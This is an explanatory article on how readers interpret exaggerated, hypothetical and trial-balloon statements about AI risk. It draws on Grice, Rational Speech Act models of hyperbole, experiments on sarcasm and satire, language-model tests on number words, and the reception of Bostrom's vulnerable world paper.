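# Interpreting hyperbole and trial balloons in public statements about AI risk

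## The kinds of extreme statement and the cues that separate them

People who build, study or comment on artificial intelligence (AI) often make extreme public statements about its dangers. A statement is extreme in this sense if its literal content is far outside what most readers expect. Some speakers mean such a statement as a plain warning or demand. Others are exaggerating, inventing an example, or following an idea to a conclusion they reject. The words alone often fit several of these readings, so readers use the surrounding text, the occasion and what they know about the speaker to interpret them. Pragmatics, the part of linguistics and philosophy that deals with what speakers mean beyond the literal meaning of their words, studies how readers do this.

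### Five readings of one sentence

Take an invented sentence: "Governments should switch off every AI data centre."

Taken at face value, "Governments should switch off data centres" is a literal proposal, a measure that the speaker wants governments to adopt as stated. Someone who makes it also accepts the harm it would do, and should be able to say what would happen to hospitals whose software runs in those data centres. Many proposals are conditional. Someone who says "If a country breaks the treaty, governments should switch off its data centres" wants nothing switched off while the treaty holds. Statements about the future differ in a similar way. Someone who says "AI will kill everyone" is making a literal prediction and is wrong if it does not happen, whereas "AI could kill everyone" is a possibility claim, which a person can make while putting the odds at one in a thousand.

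The same sentence could be hyperbole, a deliberate exaggeration, as in "Another chatbot giving children medical advice! Governments should switch off every AI data centre." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, people who use figures of speech generally do not mean what they say and expect their audience to see that. The speaker is still making a claim, usually a weaker one in the same direction. Here the claim is that chatbots are doing harm and governments are responding too slowly.

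Putting "imagine" in front of an extreme statement makes it a thought experiment, an invented case that tests an idea, as in "Imagine that governments switched off every AI data centre tonight. What would have stopped working by morning?" *Thought Experiments* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual procedure as imagining a situation, letting it run, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. The speaker is responsible for the conclusion but need not believe or want anything in the set-up. In a well-known example from that entry, the philosopher Judith Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up attached to an unconscious violinist who will die if unhooked. She uses the case to argue that abortion may be permissible even if a fetus has a right to life, which she grants for the sake of argument but does not believe.

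In a reductio ad absurdum, the speaker accepts a claim for the sake of argument to show that it leads to something unacceptable. For example, a speaker might say, "If any risk of disaster, however small, justified a ban, governments should switch off every AI data centre and close every virology laboratory as well." This speaker opposes switching off the data centres and expects the reader to oppose it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes cases where the consequence is a contradiction, where it is false, and where it is merely implausible or anomalous, and adds that the method works on policies and practices as well as on statements. Its legal illustration is a will that lets a man's sister pick any three of his valuables. She picks the house and two pieces of costume jewellery. A judge would refuse, because the same rule would let her take the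 house, the bank account and the family business, which would all but disinherit the man's daughter. Policy arguments about AI mostly resemble the judge's, in that they lead to an outcome the speaker finds intolerable rather than to a contradiction. A reader who finds that outcome tolerable will mistake the reductio for a proposal.

Finally, the sentence may be a trial balloon, an idea made public to see how people react before anyone commits to it. For example, a newspaper might report that officials "are looking at" switching off every AI data centre. The Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *trial balloon* traces the phrase to the 1930s and the French *ballon d'essai*. According to Political Dictionary's *Trial Balloon*, officials usually float one by leaking it to the press, and tend to follow through if the response is good. Because the speaker hasn't promised anything, this reading is hard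 to confirm when the statement is made. Dictionary.com's *trial balloon* gives the example of a candidate whose speech on free trade "must have been a trial balloon", since the audience was hostile and he has not mentioned the subject again. This inference relies on his later silence, which would also fit a candidate who had sincerely proposed free trade and then lost his nerve.

### How listeners get past the literal meaning

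Most later work on this process starts from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice argued that conversation is normally cooperative, and that participants expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He spelled out this cooperative principle in maxims: be as informative as necessary, be relevant, be clear, and do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

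A liar violates the maxim of truthfulness and hopes that nobody notices, whereas someone who exaggerates flouts it, breaking it so blatantly that the listener is supposed to notice. Grice's example of hyperbole is "Every nice girl loves a sailor." A listener might reason about the data-centre sentence as follows. She has said that governments should switch off every AI data centre, but she cannot want that, since she runs her business on them. She is not hiding the mismatch, so she is not trying to deceive me, and nothing suggests that she has stopped trying to communicate. She must therefore mean something related that she could believe, such as that governments should regulate the industry much more strictly, and she knows that I can work this out. Grice called a meaning that listeners infer in this way a conversational implicature. Researchers have since built a formal model of this sort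 of reasoning and tested it in experiments.

Grice wrote that a listener works out the implied meaning from the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all this available and know that they do. That last assumption often fails with AI risk. An exaggeration is obvious only to people who agree about what is absurd, and readers have very different priors (how probable they thought something was before hearing the statement). A reader who finds human extinction by AI ridiculous will tend to assume that the speaker privately does too, and will hear hyperbole in a sentence the speaker means literally. Readers who already expect extinction can make the opposite mistake and take an exaggeration literally.

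A reader can correctly see that a speaker cannot mean her words literally and still not know what she does mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature gives the example of a truck driver who radios from a blizzard that "the weather's lovely". He is probably being ironic, but he might be speaking metaphorically about how well he and his partner are getting on. Grice accepted a version of this point, writing that the list of explanations that would make sense of a remark may be open, and that what the speaker implied is then indeterminate to the same degree.

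An extreme statement may also not be a figure of speech at all. Lee and Wilks point out in *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* that a speaker who says something apparently false may be flouting a maxim, deceiving, or simply mistaken, and the listener has to decide which beliefs to ascribe to her. If an executive says his company's product might end civilisation and a listener thinks this untrue, the executive could be exaggerating for effect, lying to make the product sound powerful, or wrong, or the listener could be wrong. The listener also cannot always presume that the speaker is cooperating. The encyclopedia entry notes that an interrogator would be foolish to presume this of a prisoner, and a company, its critics and a legislator arguing in public about AI do not share all their goals either.

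### Cues, and how each can mislead

A cue is any feature of the wording, setting or speaker that helps a reader decide what the speaker means. The most direct cue is an explicit label. "Imagine" usually introduces a thought experiment, though politicians and advertisers also use it to introduce things they want to happen. People generally say "this sounds crazy" before a claim they believe and expect others to resist, but a hurried reader can take it to mean they aren't serious. Labels also give speakers deniability, since anyone can call a plan "just a thought experiment".

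Conditionals are a less reliable cue than they seem. An "if" signals that the main clause depends on a condition, but readers need other evidence to judge whether the speaker expects that condition to come true, thinks it impossible or is trying to refute it. In two examples from an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a speaker uses "If that is true, then pigs can fly" to reject a claim and "If I were you, I would accept his offer" to give advice. According to the same entry, reductio has the same basic format as reasoning that starts from an impossible supposition only to trace what would follow from it, but the arguer's aim is different.

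Careful speakers use "could" for possibilities and "will" for predictions, but the words alone don't reliably separate the two kinds of claim. What a weak word conveys depends on context. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, but in reply to someone who asks whether you know that all athletes smoke, it conveys that you don't know. "AI could kill everyone" seems to work the same way. One speaker says "could" because she thinks the outcome is unlikely, another because she has no idea how likely it is, and a third expects the worst but is being careful in front of a journalist. "Will" is also common in hyperbole, as when people say that the stairs at work will kill them.

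Specific detail makes readers more likely to take a statement literally. A proposal with a named agency, a date and a budget looks like something somebody means to carry out. But good thought experiments are also full of detail, because they depend on readers feeling that they are seeing the thing happen. Grice recognized the general risk that listeners who get more information than they need may think the excess has some particular point.

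A reader can often infer the purpose of an exchange from its setting. Audiences expect speakers to follow the maxims about truth and relevance in sworn testimony but not in a comedy routine. Setting is an imperfect cue, though, because witnesses make jokes and people announce serious policy ideas on podcasts. Speakers also tend to mark irony and hyperbole by intonation, which helps listeners but is lost in a transcript.

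The speaker's record and conduct supply the background knowledge in Grice's list. Someone who has argued for the same ban for ten years probably means it this time. But readers often know a record only by reputation, people change their minds, and habitual exaggerators are sometimes serious. Conduct seems better evidence because the speaker gives something up by resigning, selling shares or paying lawyers to draft a bill. Still, the same conduct can fit opposite beliefs. An engineer who warns of extinction and keeps building AI systems may not believe the warning, or he may equally believe it and think that someone less careful would replace him if he quit.

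The remaining cue is later clarification. A speaker can cancel an implied meaning, but not a literal one, by adding a clause, and speakers under criticism often add that clause later. This gives them deniability, meaning they can say they did not intend the statement as people took it. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, argues that a denial prompts a reconstruction of the context in which the listener first interpreted the words, and distinguishes plausible denials from merely possible ones. For example, someone who called for switching off every data centre can claim to have been talking about electricity prices, but the claim is plausible only if electricity prices were part of the conversation.

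### Short quotations and Poe's law

Most of these cues are outside the sentence that people repeat. If a quotation omits the opening clause of the reductio above and stops after "data centre", it reads "governments should switch off every AI data centre". Every word is accurate, but the quotation states the opposite of the speaker's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a grammatical parallel. "The queen is English and therefore brave" implies that bravery follows from being English, but a speaker who puts those words after an "if" clause that already supposes the connection doesn't imply it. A reporter who quotes only the second half restores an implication that the speaker never made. A short extract can just as easily omit an "imagine", the joke before it, or the later paragraph in which the speaker explains what she is not proposing, and the quotation marks encourage readers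 to trust the extract.

Sometimes the speaker gives no sign of joking. In a 2005 forum debate about creationism, Nathan Poe wrote that without "a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor," any parody of a creationist would be mistaken by someone for the real thing, a claim now known as Poe's law. Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, distinguishes several versions of it. The weak version is only that some readers will consistently mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincerity. His example is Landover Baptist, a parody church website that linked to a shop selling atheist T-shirts. Most of the mail it published still came from people scolding its writers for misunderstanding Christianity, though Aikin suspects that the owners preferred to print letters from people who had missed the joke. A stronger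 version is that every parody page has a sincere counterpart at least as extreme. If so, and if the parodist leaves no overt sign, readers can't tell from the content which of the two they are reading, and they assume by default that it is sincere.

Aikin was clarifying the law and did not claim to have shown that it is true. His subject was religion, but the condition that the stronger version depends on also holds in arguments about AI. Some people sincerely believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, so readers cannot distinguish them from a satirist who writes the same thing without any sign of irony. Readers can also mistake sincere statements for parody. When a site called Objective Ministries reported on a creationist science fair, many commenters on a forum about hoaxes decided that it must be a parody. People who know that parodies are common can use that knowledge to dismiss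 a statement that its author meant.

### Judging whether a reading was right

A reading is accurate if it matches what the speaker meant at the time. Nobody can inspect that directly, so the test is to compare the reading with the full original text and with the speaker's later account and actions.

The original text deserves the most weight because the speaker chose the words before anyone had reacted. The speaker's later account is the only direct testimony about intention, but it may be self-serving. A speaker has good reason to call a remark a joke after it causes outrage, and some reason to call a joke a forecast after it comes true. The later account deserves more weight when it agrees with something in the original, when the speaker had said the same thing earlier to a different audience, or when it doesn't benefit the speaker. The speaker's conduct can help decide between the text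 and the later account when they conflict and are equally convincing, within the limits that the engineer's case shows.

Sometimes the comparison will not produce a single answer. For Grice, a speaker implies something if he intends the listener to think it "or is at least willing to allow" it, and a person who floats an idea, or enjoys the attention that an ambiguous warning brings, may be willing to allow two readings. How much of the text the reader saw also matters. Someone who saw only eight words of a reductio and took them for a demand was wrong about the speaker, but may have read those words sensibly. In that case, the mistake lies with whoever shortened the quotation.

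## How readers infer that words are not meant literally

Grice explained how a listener can get from a speaker's words to her meaning, but his account does not predict how likely a listener is to take a particular sentence as exaggeration. The Rational Speech Act model makes this prediction by representing the listener's reasoning as a probability calculation. In the model, speakers choose their words by considering how listeners will interpret them, and listeners work out what a speaker means by considering why she would choose those words.

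*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates the basic version with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who must identify one of them with a single word says "blue". The word literally fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. A listener who considers this assigns the blue square a probability of 60%.

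The basic model cannot handle exaggeration. Its speaker never says anything she knows to be false, so its listener gives zero probability to any meaning that contradicts the words. If he heard that a cup of coffee cost a million dollars, he would have to conclude that it did.

### A model of hyperbole

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, gave the speaker a feeling about the price as well as knowledge of it, and let her choose to convey only one of the two. Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question a speaker is answering. "A million dollars" is a useless answer to "What did the coffee cost?" but a very clear answer to "How do you feel about what it cost?"

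The calculation has three layers. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, who believes every number he hears. When the speaker utters the number *u*, he concludes that the price *s* equals *u*. He then guesses her feeling *a* (whether she finds the item too expensive) from what he knows about how people react to such a price:

$$L_0(s,a \mid u) = \begin{cases} P_A(a \mid s) & \text{if } s = u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

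The next layer is the speaker. She has a goal *g*, which is to convey the price, the feeling or both. She prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer on that subject, and she doesn't care what else he comes to believe:

$$S_1(u \mid s,a,g) \propto L_0(g(s,a) \mid u)\, e^{-C(u)}$$

Here *g(s,a)* is the part of the meaning that her goal concerns, and *C(u)* is the effort of saying the words, which is greater for "1,001" than for "1,000". The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the total turns the values into probabilities.

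At the top is the pragmatic listener, who represents an ordinary person. He knows neither the price nor the speaker's goal. He therefore goes through every combination and asks how likely a speaker in that position would be to say what he has just heard:

$$L_1(s,a \mid u) \propto \sum_{g} P_S(s)\, P_A(a \mid s)\, P_G(g)\, S_1(u \mid s,a,g)$$

Here *P_S* is his prior for each price, and *P_G* treats all the goals as equally likely.

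Suppose someone has bought an electric kettle and says, "It cost 10,000 dollars." The web textbook chapter *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion* gives the priors that Kao and colleagues collected for kettles. Pyro's *Understanding Hyperbole using RSA*, a tutorial for a programming language, uses the same priors in a simpler version of the model, with three goals and no penalty for awkward numbers. Treating near-identical prices such as 50 and 51 dollars as one leaves five prices, few enough to work through by hand.

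| Price in dollars | Prior probability | Probability that a buyer finds it too expensive | Probability after "It cost 10,000 dollars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 32% | 46% |
| 500 | 11% | 79% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 99% | 30% |

The last column comes from the following reasoning. A buyer who wants to convey the price, with or without her feeling about it, says "10,000" only if she paid that much. A buyer who wants to convey only that the kettle was too expensive picks among the five numbers in proportion to how strongly each would suggest annoyance to the literal listener. That strength is 0.99 for "10,000", out of a total of 3.94 for all five, so she says "10,000" about 25% of the time, compared with 8% for "50". A buyer who wants to convey that the price was fine says "10,000" about 1% of the time.

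The listener multiplies these figures by the priors. A price of 10,000 dollars has a prior of 0.0203, but it fits the sentence under all three goals, which gives it a weight of 0.0203 + 0.0203 + 0.0050 = 0.0456. A price of 50 dollars fits only if the buyer is talking about her feelings, but its prior is so much higher that its weight is 0.0712. After including the other prices, the listener gives a 30% probability to the literal price and 70% to a lower one. He is now 95% sure that the buyer found the kettle too expensive, up from 42% before she spoke.

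Thirty per cent is still a high probability for a 10,000-dollar kettle. One reason for the high figure is that the people who supplied the priors gave that price a 2% chance, which is surely too much. Raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and Kao and colleagues adjusted for this when they compared the full model with people's answers.

The result in this example depends mostly on the listener's prior beliefs about what kettles cost. A listener at an auction of royal antiques might think there is a 50% chance that any given kettle costs 10,000 dollars. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, he ends up 95% sure that the buyer means the number literally.

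### How closely the model matches people

Kao and colleagues tested the model on kettles, watches and laptops. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 15 short scenes in which someone buys an item, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and the buyer answers with a price between about 50 and 10,000 dollars. The participants then rated how likely the item was to have cost each of ten amounts. Separate groups of 30 had supplied the priors without seeing the buyer's answers.

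People were more likely to read a price as an exaggeration when a different group had rated that price as improbable for the item. Across all combinations of stated and possible prices, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the participants' was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers had tuned two of the model's settings to the same ratings, which somewhat improves the fit. Comparisons with simpler versions give better evidence that the model's parts are needed. A version without alternative goals predicted a literal reading of every price, even though it still contained the information about feelings. When all prices had equal priors, the model did not reproduce the differences between kettles, watches and laptops.

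A second experiment, with 160 participants, tested whether exaggeration conveys feeling. Participants were told the true price and rated how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive. They saw more annoyance in a buyer who overstated the price than in one who paid the same amount and reported it accurately. The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.78. The ratings were noisy, so no model could have matched them perfectly.

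In the first experiment, people also took round numbers less exactly than sharp ones. They were more likely to read "1,001 dollars" as exact than "1,000 dollars", which could easily mean 1,001. Something similar may happen when people give odds for an AI catastrophe. A researcher who says "10%" may intend a rough impression, while one who says "11.3%" will sound as if she has calculated it. Kao and colleagues tested prices, not probabilities, so this is only a plausible extension.

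The speaker in Kao and colleagues' model may say a false number, but only to give an accurate impression of how she feels. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes this honest hyperbole from a dishonest kind, which emphasises something whether or not the emphasis reflects the truth. A listener who applies the model to dishonest hyperbole will correctly reject the literal number but overestimate how strongly the speaker feels.

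### Two readers of "AI could kill us all"

The same reasoning applies to a sentence about AI, although the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Someone says, "AI could kill us all." A reader considers two possibilities: the speaker means it literally, or she means only "I am very worried". Suppose that a speaker who means it literally would choose this sentence with a probability of 0.5, and one who is only very worried would choose it with a probability of 0.1. If *p* is the reader's prior for the literal meaning, Bayes' rule gives the probability after hearing the sentence:

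$$P(\text{literal} \mid \text{sentence}) = \frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

A reader with a prior of 0.5 for the literal meaning ends at 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%, and takes the sentence as a warning about extinction. A reader with a prior of 0.02 ends at 0.01 / 0.108, or 9%, and takes it as a figure of speech. They differ only because of their priors, since for both of them the sentence multiplied the odds of the literal meaning by five.

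Everyone gives the literal meaning of "The office coffee could kill us all" a tiny prior, say one in a thousand, and the same calculation raises it only to about half a percent. Hyperbole is easy to spot when everyone agrees that the literal content is absurd. In arguments about AI risk, people disagree about whether it is absurd, so they also disagree about who is exaggerating.

Further cues can narrow the gap between the two readers. Suppose the speaker adds, "I mean that literally," and a literal speaker is ten times as likely to add this as one who is only worried. The sceptical reader's probability that the speaker is being literal then rises from 9% to about 51%, and the other reader's from 83% to 98%. The true ratio may be lower than ten, because people also say "literally" when they exaggerate.

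The prior in this calculation is about what the speaker means, but readers can easily replace it with their own estimate of whether the claim is true. The difference hardly matters when someone says what she paid for a kettle, because she knows the price, and a listener who thinks it impossible can be fairly sure that she didn't pay it. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about what AI will do, so a speaker can only report what she believes, which her reader may find ridiculous. A reader who is certain that AI poses no danger should still give the literal meaning a high prior if the speaker has spent years arguing that it does, and he can then conclude that she is sincere but wrong.

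A surprising statement can also change what a listener believes about the world. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that Kevin, who was watching, said, "Some of the marbles sank." Participants inferred that some had not, even though marbles normally sink. To explain this, the researchers extended their model so that the listener can decide that the situation is abnormal and that marbles sometimes float in it. Similarly, readers surprised by a respected AI scientist's warning can keep their view of AI and conclude that she is exaggerating, or take her words at face value and conclude that their view was wrong.

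### Sarcasm in e-mail

The model's speaker chooses her words with the listener's knowledge in mind, but real writers are less careful. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone in writing, without gesture, emphasis or intonation. People tended to overestimate how effectively they could communicate by e-mail. The researchers attributed this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. A writer who intends a sentence as sarcasm "hears" it in a sarcastic voice and finds it hard to imagine the sentence without that voice.

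According to the British Psychological Society's summary, one of the experiments tried to change what senders were hearing by showing some of them a video of a joke being performed before they e-mailed the joke to someone else. These participants were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it. They apparently still had the performance in mind, although the recipient got only the text.

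Speakers can be more prone to overestimate how clearly they convey their meaning when they know the audience well. Carter, Epley and colleagues (2011), in *The Closeness-Communication Bias*, asked people to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases. Speakers overestimated their success more when the listener was a friend or spouse than when it was a stranger. The researchers argue that people keep track of what strangers know because they have to, but are less careful to do so with friends.

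These experiments did not involve AI, but the same conditions are common in public arguments about it. A researcher who posts "well, we're all dead" after a new model comes out may hear it as a dry joke, and she is probably thinking of colleagues who know her views and sense of humour. Strangers have only the words, and some of them know that other people in the field would write the same thing in earnest. If she later says she was joking, she may be telling the truth but still be wrong to think that readers should have noticed.

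### Who thought Stephen Colbert was joking

Readers also differ in what they expect a speaker to believe. The comedian Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative commentator on his television programme *The Colbert Report* and stayed in character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) used the programme in an experiment with 332 participants to study how political views affect the reading of ambiguous comedy. The participants watched a three-minute clip from 2006 in which Colbert discusses media coverage of the Iraq war with the left-wing radio host Amy Goodman (Pacific Standard, *The Truthiness of The Colbert Report*).

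Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how funny they found Colbert, but they differed in what they thought he meant. Conservatives were more likely to report that he was only pretending to joke and believed what he said, while liberals were more likely to report that he was using satire and was not serious. The more conservative a participant was, the more they thought Colbert disliked liberalism. Columbia Journalism Review wrote that both groups thought he was on their side, and that the result mirrored a study 35 years earlier of viewers of the sitcom *All in the Family*.

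The paper's subtitle refers to "the motivation to see what you want to see", and wishful thinking may well be part of the explanation, but differences in prior beliefs alone would produce much the same pattern. Conservative viewers heard Colbert express opinions that they and many of their friends sincerely held, so they had little reason to look for a non-literal meaning. To liberal viewers the same opinions sounded absurd, which is the usual signal that a speaker is not serious. If this is right, the liberals read Colbert more accurately mainly because his actual views were closer to theirs, and they might do badly with a satirist who played an extreme liberal.

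The experiment cannot show whether they would. LaMarre explained in WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire* that testing the other direction would need a performer who stayed vague and in character both on and off camera, and that the test would be very hard to run until someone found one. The study therefore does not establish that conservatives are worse at recognising satire.

For statements about AI, the closest parallel to political ideology is a reader's existing view of the danger.

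### Language models as readers of exaggeration

Many people now read the news through summaries written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) repeated the kettle, watch and laptop experiments with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model every question ten times and averaged the answers.

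All three models took exaggerated prices too literally. Their answers correlated with those of Kao and colleagues' participants at 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.53 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. Only Claude consistently gave more weight to exaggeration as the stated price rose, and its answers were closest to people's for kettles. Unlike people, the models were more likely to interpret "50 dollars" as exact than "51 dollars". When asked how the buyer felt, GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished exaggerated prices from accurate ones. Claude inferred less annoyance from exaggerated prices than from accurate ones, whereas people infer more.

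The models had roughly the right background information about kettle prices but did not apply it when asked what the buyer's sentence meant. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models how likely various prices were, the answers correlated with people's at about 0.9. The researchers then put each model's own priors into the Rational Speech Act formulas, and the results correlated with people's interpretations at more than 0.9.

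Showing the models a worked example raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. In the example, a woman says that her toaster cost 1,000 dollars, and the text reasons through her possible goals and the usual price of toasters. A shorter example that discussed only the usual price raised the correlations further, to between 0.60 and 0.77. All three models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so these scores are not a guide to current systems. The method can still show whether a system that misreads an exaggeration lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it.

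Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, changed the model itself. Kao and colleagues' version needs to know what a speaker might be trying to convey by exaggerating, such as annoyance about a price, and researchers have to specify this for every new subject. The 2025 version asks instead which rhetorical strategy *r* the speaker is using: literal speech, hyperbole, understatement, irony and so on. Each strategy has a rule that links words to meanings. For prices, the hyperbole rule accepts any true price more than 10 dollars below the stated one. The listener works out the meaning *m* of the words *u* in context *c* under each strategy, and then averages the results according to how likely each strategy is:

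$$L_1(m \mid c,u) = \sum_{r} L_1(m \mid c,u,r)\, P(r \mid c,u)$$

The new version did slightly worse than the old one on the kettle, watch and laptop data. Its probabilities differed from people's by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the old version. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues think this is because they treated all the strategies as equally likely for every sentence, so even "The kettle cost 51 dollars" had a fair chance of being an understatement. For a set of remarks about the weather, some of them ironic, they instead used people's judgements of how likely irony was. The new version did slightly better on these remarks, with a difference of 12.3 points compared with 12.8.

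The change suits public statements about AI, because a reader can often tell that an executive is exaggerating without knowing whether he wants to frighten legislators, impress investors or get attention. But the reader still has to estimate how likely the executive is to exaggerate on this subject, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. The paper's strategies also exclude thought experiments and reductios.

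Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then combined their version with small language models and tested it on 50 short scenes, half ironic and half sincere. In a typical ironic one, a teacher says of a pupil who has just done badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." When asked directly what the speakers in the ironic scenes meant, the model Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the correct meaning an average probability of 48%. The average rose above 80% when the calculation also accounted for whether the speaker was being ironic.

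In scenes where the speaker meant exactly what she said, by contrast, the probability Mistral gave the correct meaning fell from 95% when it was asked directly to 77% in the version that did best overall. The researchers traced the drop to the step that estimated the speaker's strategy, where Mistral gave literal speech an average probability of only 55%.

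## Invented examples taken for plans or events: Bostrom's surveillance tag and the Air Force drone

Readers of a thought experiment have to work out whether its events happened and whether its author wants them to. Some readers of a 2019 philosophy paper took its invented surveillance system for something the author wanted to build. In 2023, news reports of a US Air Force colonel's talk described an invented drone attack as a test the Air Force had run.

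### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines an alternative history under the heading "A thought experiment: easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In this version, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If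 the government bans nuclear physics, physicists wonder why, and some work it out. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them. Bostrom calls this "the optimistic scenario". In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

The hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make it "extremely likely" that civilization will be devastated, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default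 condition is roughly how the world is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

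Because the hypothesis contains an "if" and an "unless", someone can accept it and still expect civilization to survive, either because development will stop or because the world will leave the default condition in time. The hypothesis is also not, by itself, a recommendation. Bostrom writes that arguing for its truth is "not a primary purpose" of the paper. He considers the question open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

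He then asks what could protect a world in which it is true. He dismisses a general halt to research as a non-starter, but thinks slowing down the most dangerous technologies would gain time. Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. A new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of almost four factors of ten. If every factor of ten is equally likely, halving the number of attackers makes a difference in only about 8% of cases, because in the rest half as many would still be enough.

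That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Surveillance mainly helps against weapons that individuals could use. Bostrom is much less sure that it would help with an arms race in which the state that strikes first wins, and thinks it could just as easily make it worse.

### What Bostrom wrote about the freedom tag

Bostrom introduces the surveillance system as a "vignette" of what really intensive surveillance could look like. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In it, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software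 sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about US$140 a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He thinks the system would plausibly save money at that price, since it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

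Bostrom writes in an endnote that the tag's Orwellian-sounding name is "of course intentional", to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used. In another, he says that the details are "for illustration only". Smart glasses could do the same job, for example, or the software could send anonymised footage to 100 random citizens, who would vote on whether it deserved investigation.

Bostrom suggests starting with much more modest measures, including background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and better protection for whistleblowers. For surveillance on the scale of the panopticon, he claims only that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that counts in favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly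 proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He acknowledges that mass surveillance could help despots to suppress rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns readers not to infer from his brief treatment of the objections that he thinks they are weak.

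The paper's tone is not always neutral, however. In a box of policy implications on the first page, Bostrom writes that to have a general capacity to deal with black balls, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone invents the technology. He later considers building such a system in advance and keeping it on standby, and thinks the risk of doing so might be worth accepting. Readers can correctly conclude that he is more open to mass surveillance than most people, but he does not propose that governments start handing out tags.

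### How readers took it

An article from April 2019 called Bostrom's ideas "a chilling set of proposals". A member of the Extropy mailing list quoted it under the subject line *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*. The journal version of Bostrom's paper came out seven months after the article, so the journalist must have used a draft. The article also said that fitting everyone with a tag would cost less than 1% of world output if each tag cost 140 dollars. In the published paper, 140 dollars is the yearly cost of watching one person. The article's version makes the tag sound more like a product somebody plans to sell.

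Some later readers made a similar mistake. In lawrenceyan's thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter who had read the paper years earlier thought Bostrom was right about the dangers of technology but had come to dislike "his proposed solution". The commenter feared that activists would take over the system and use it to punish people for their opinions. Bostrom raises much the same worry in the paper.

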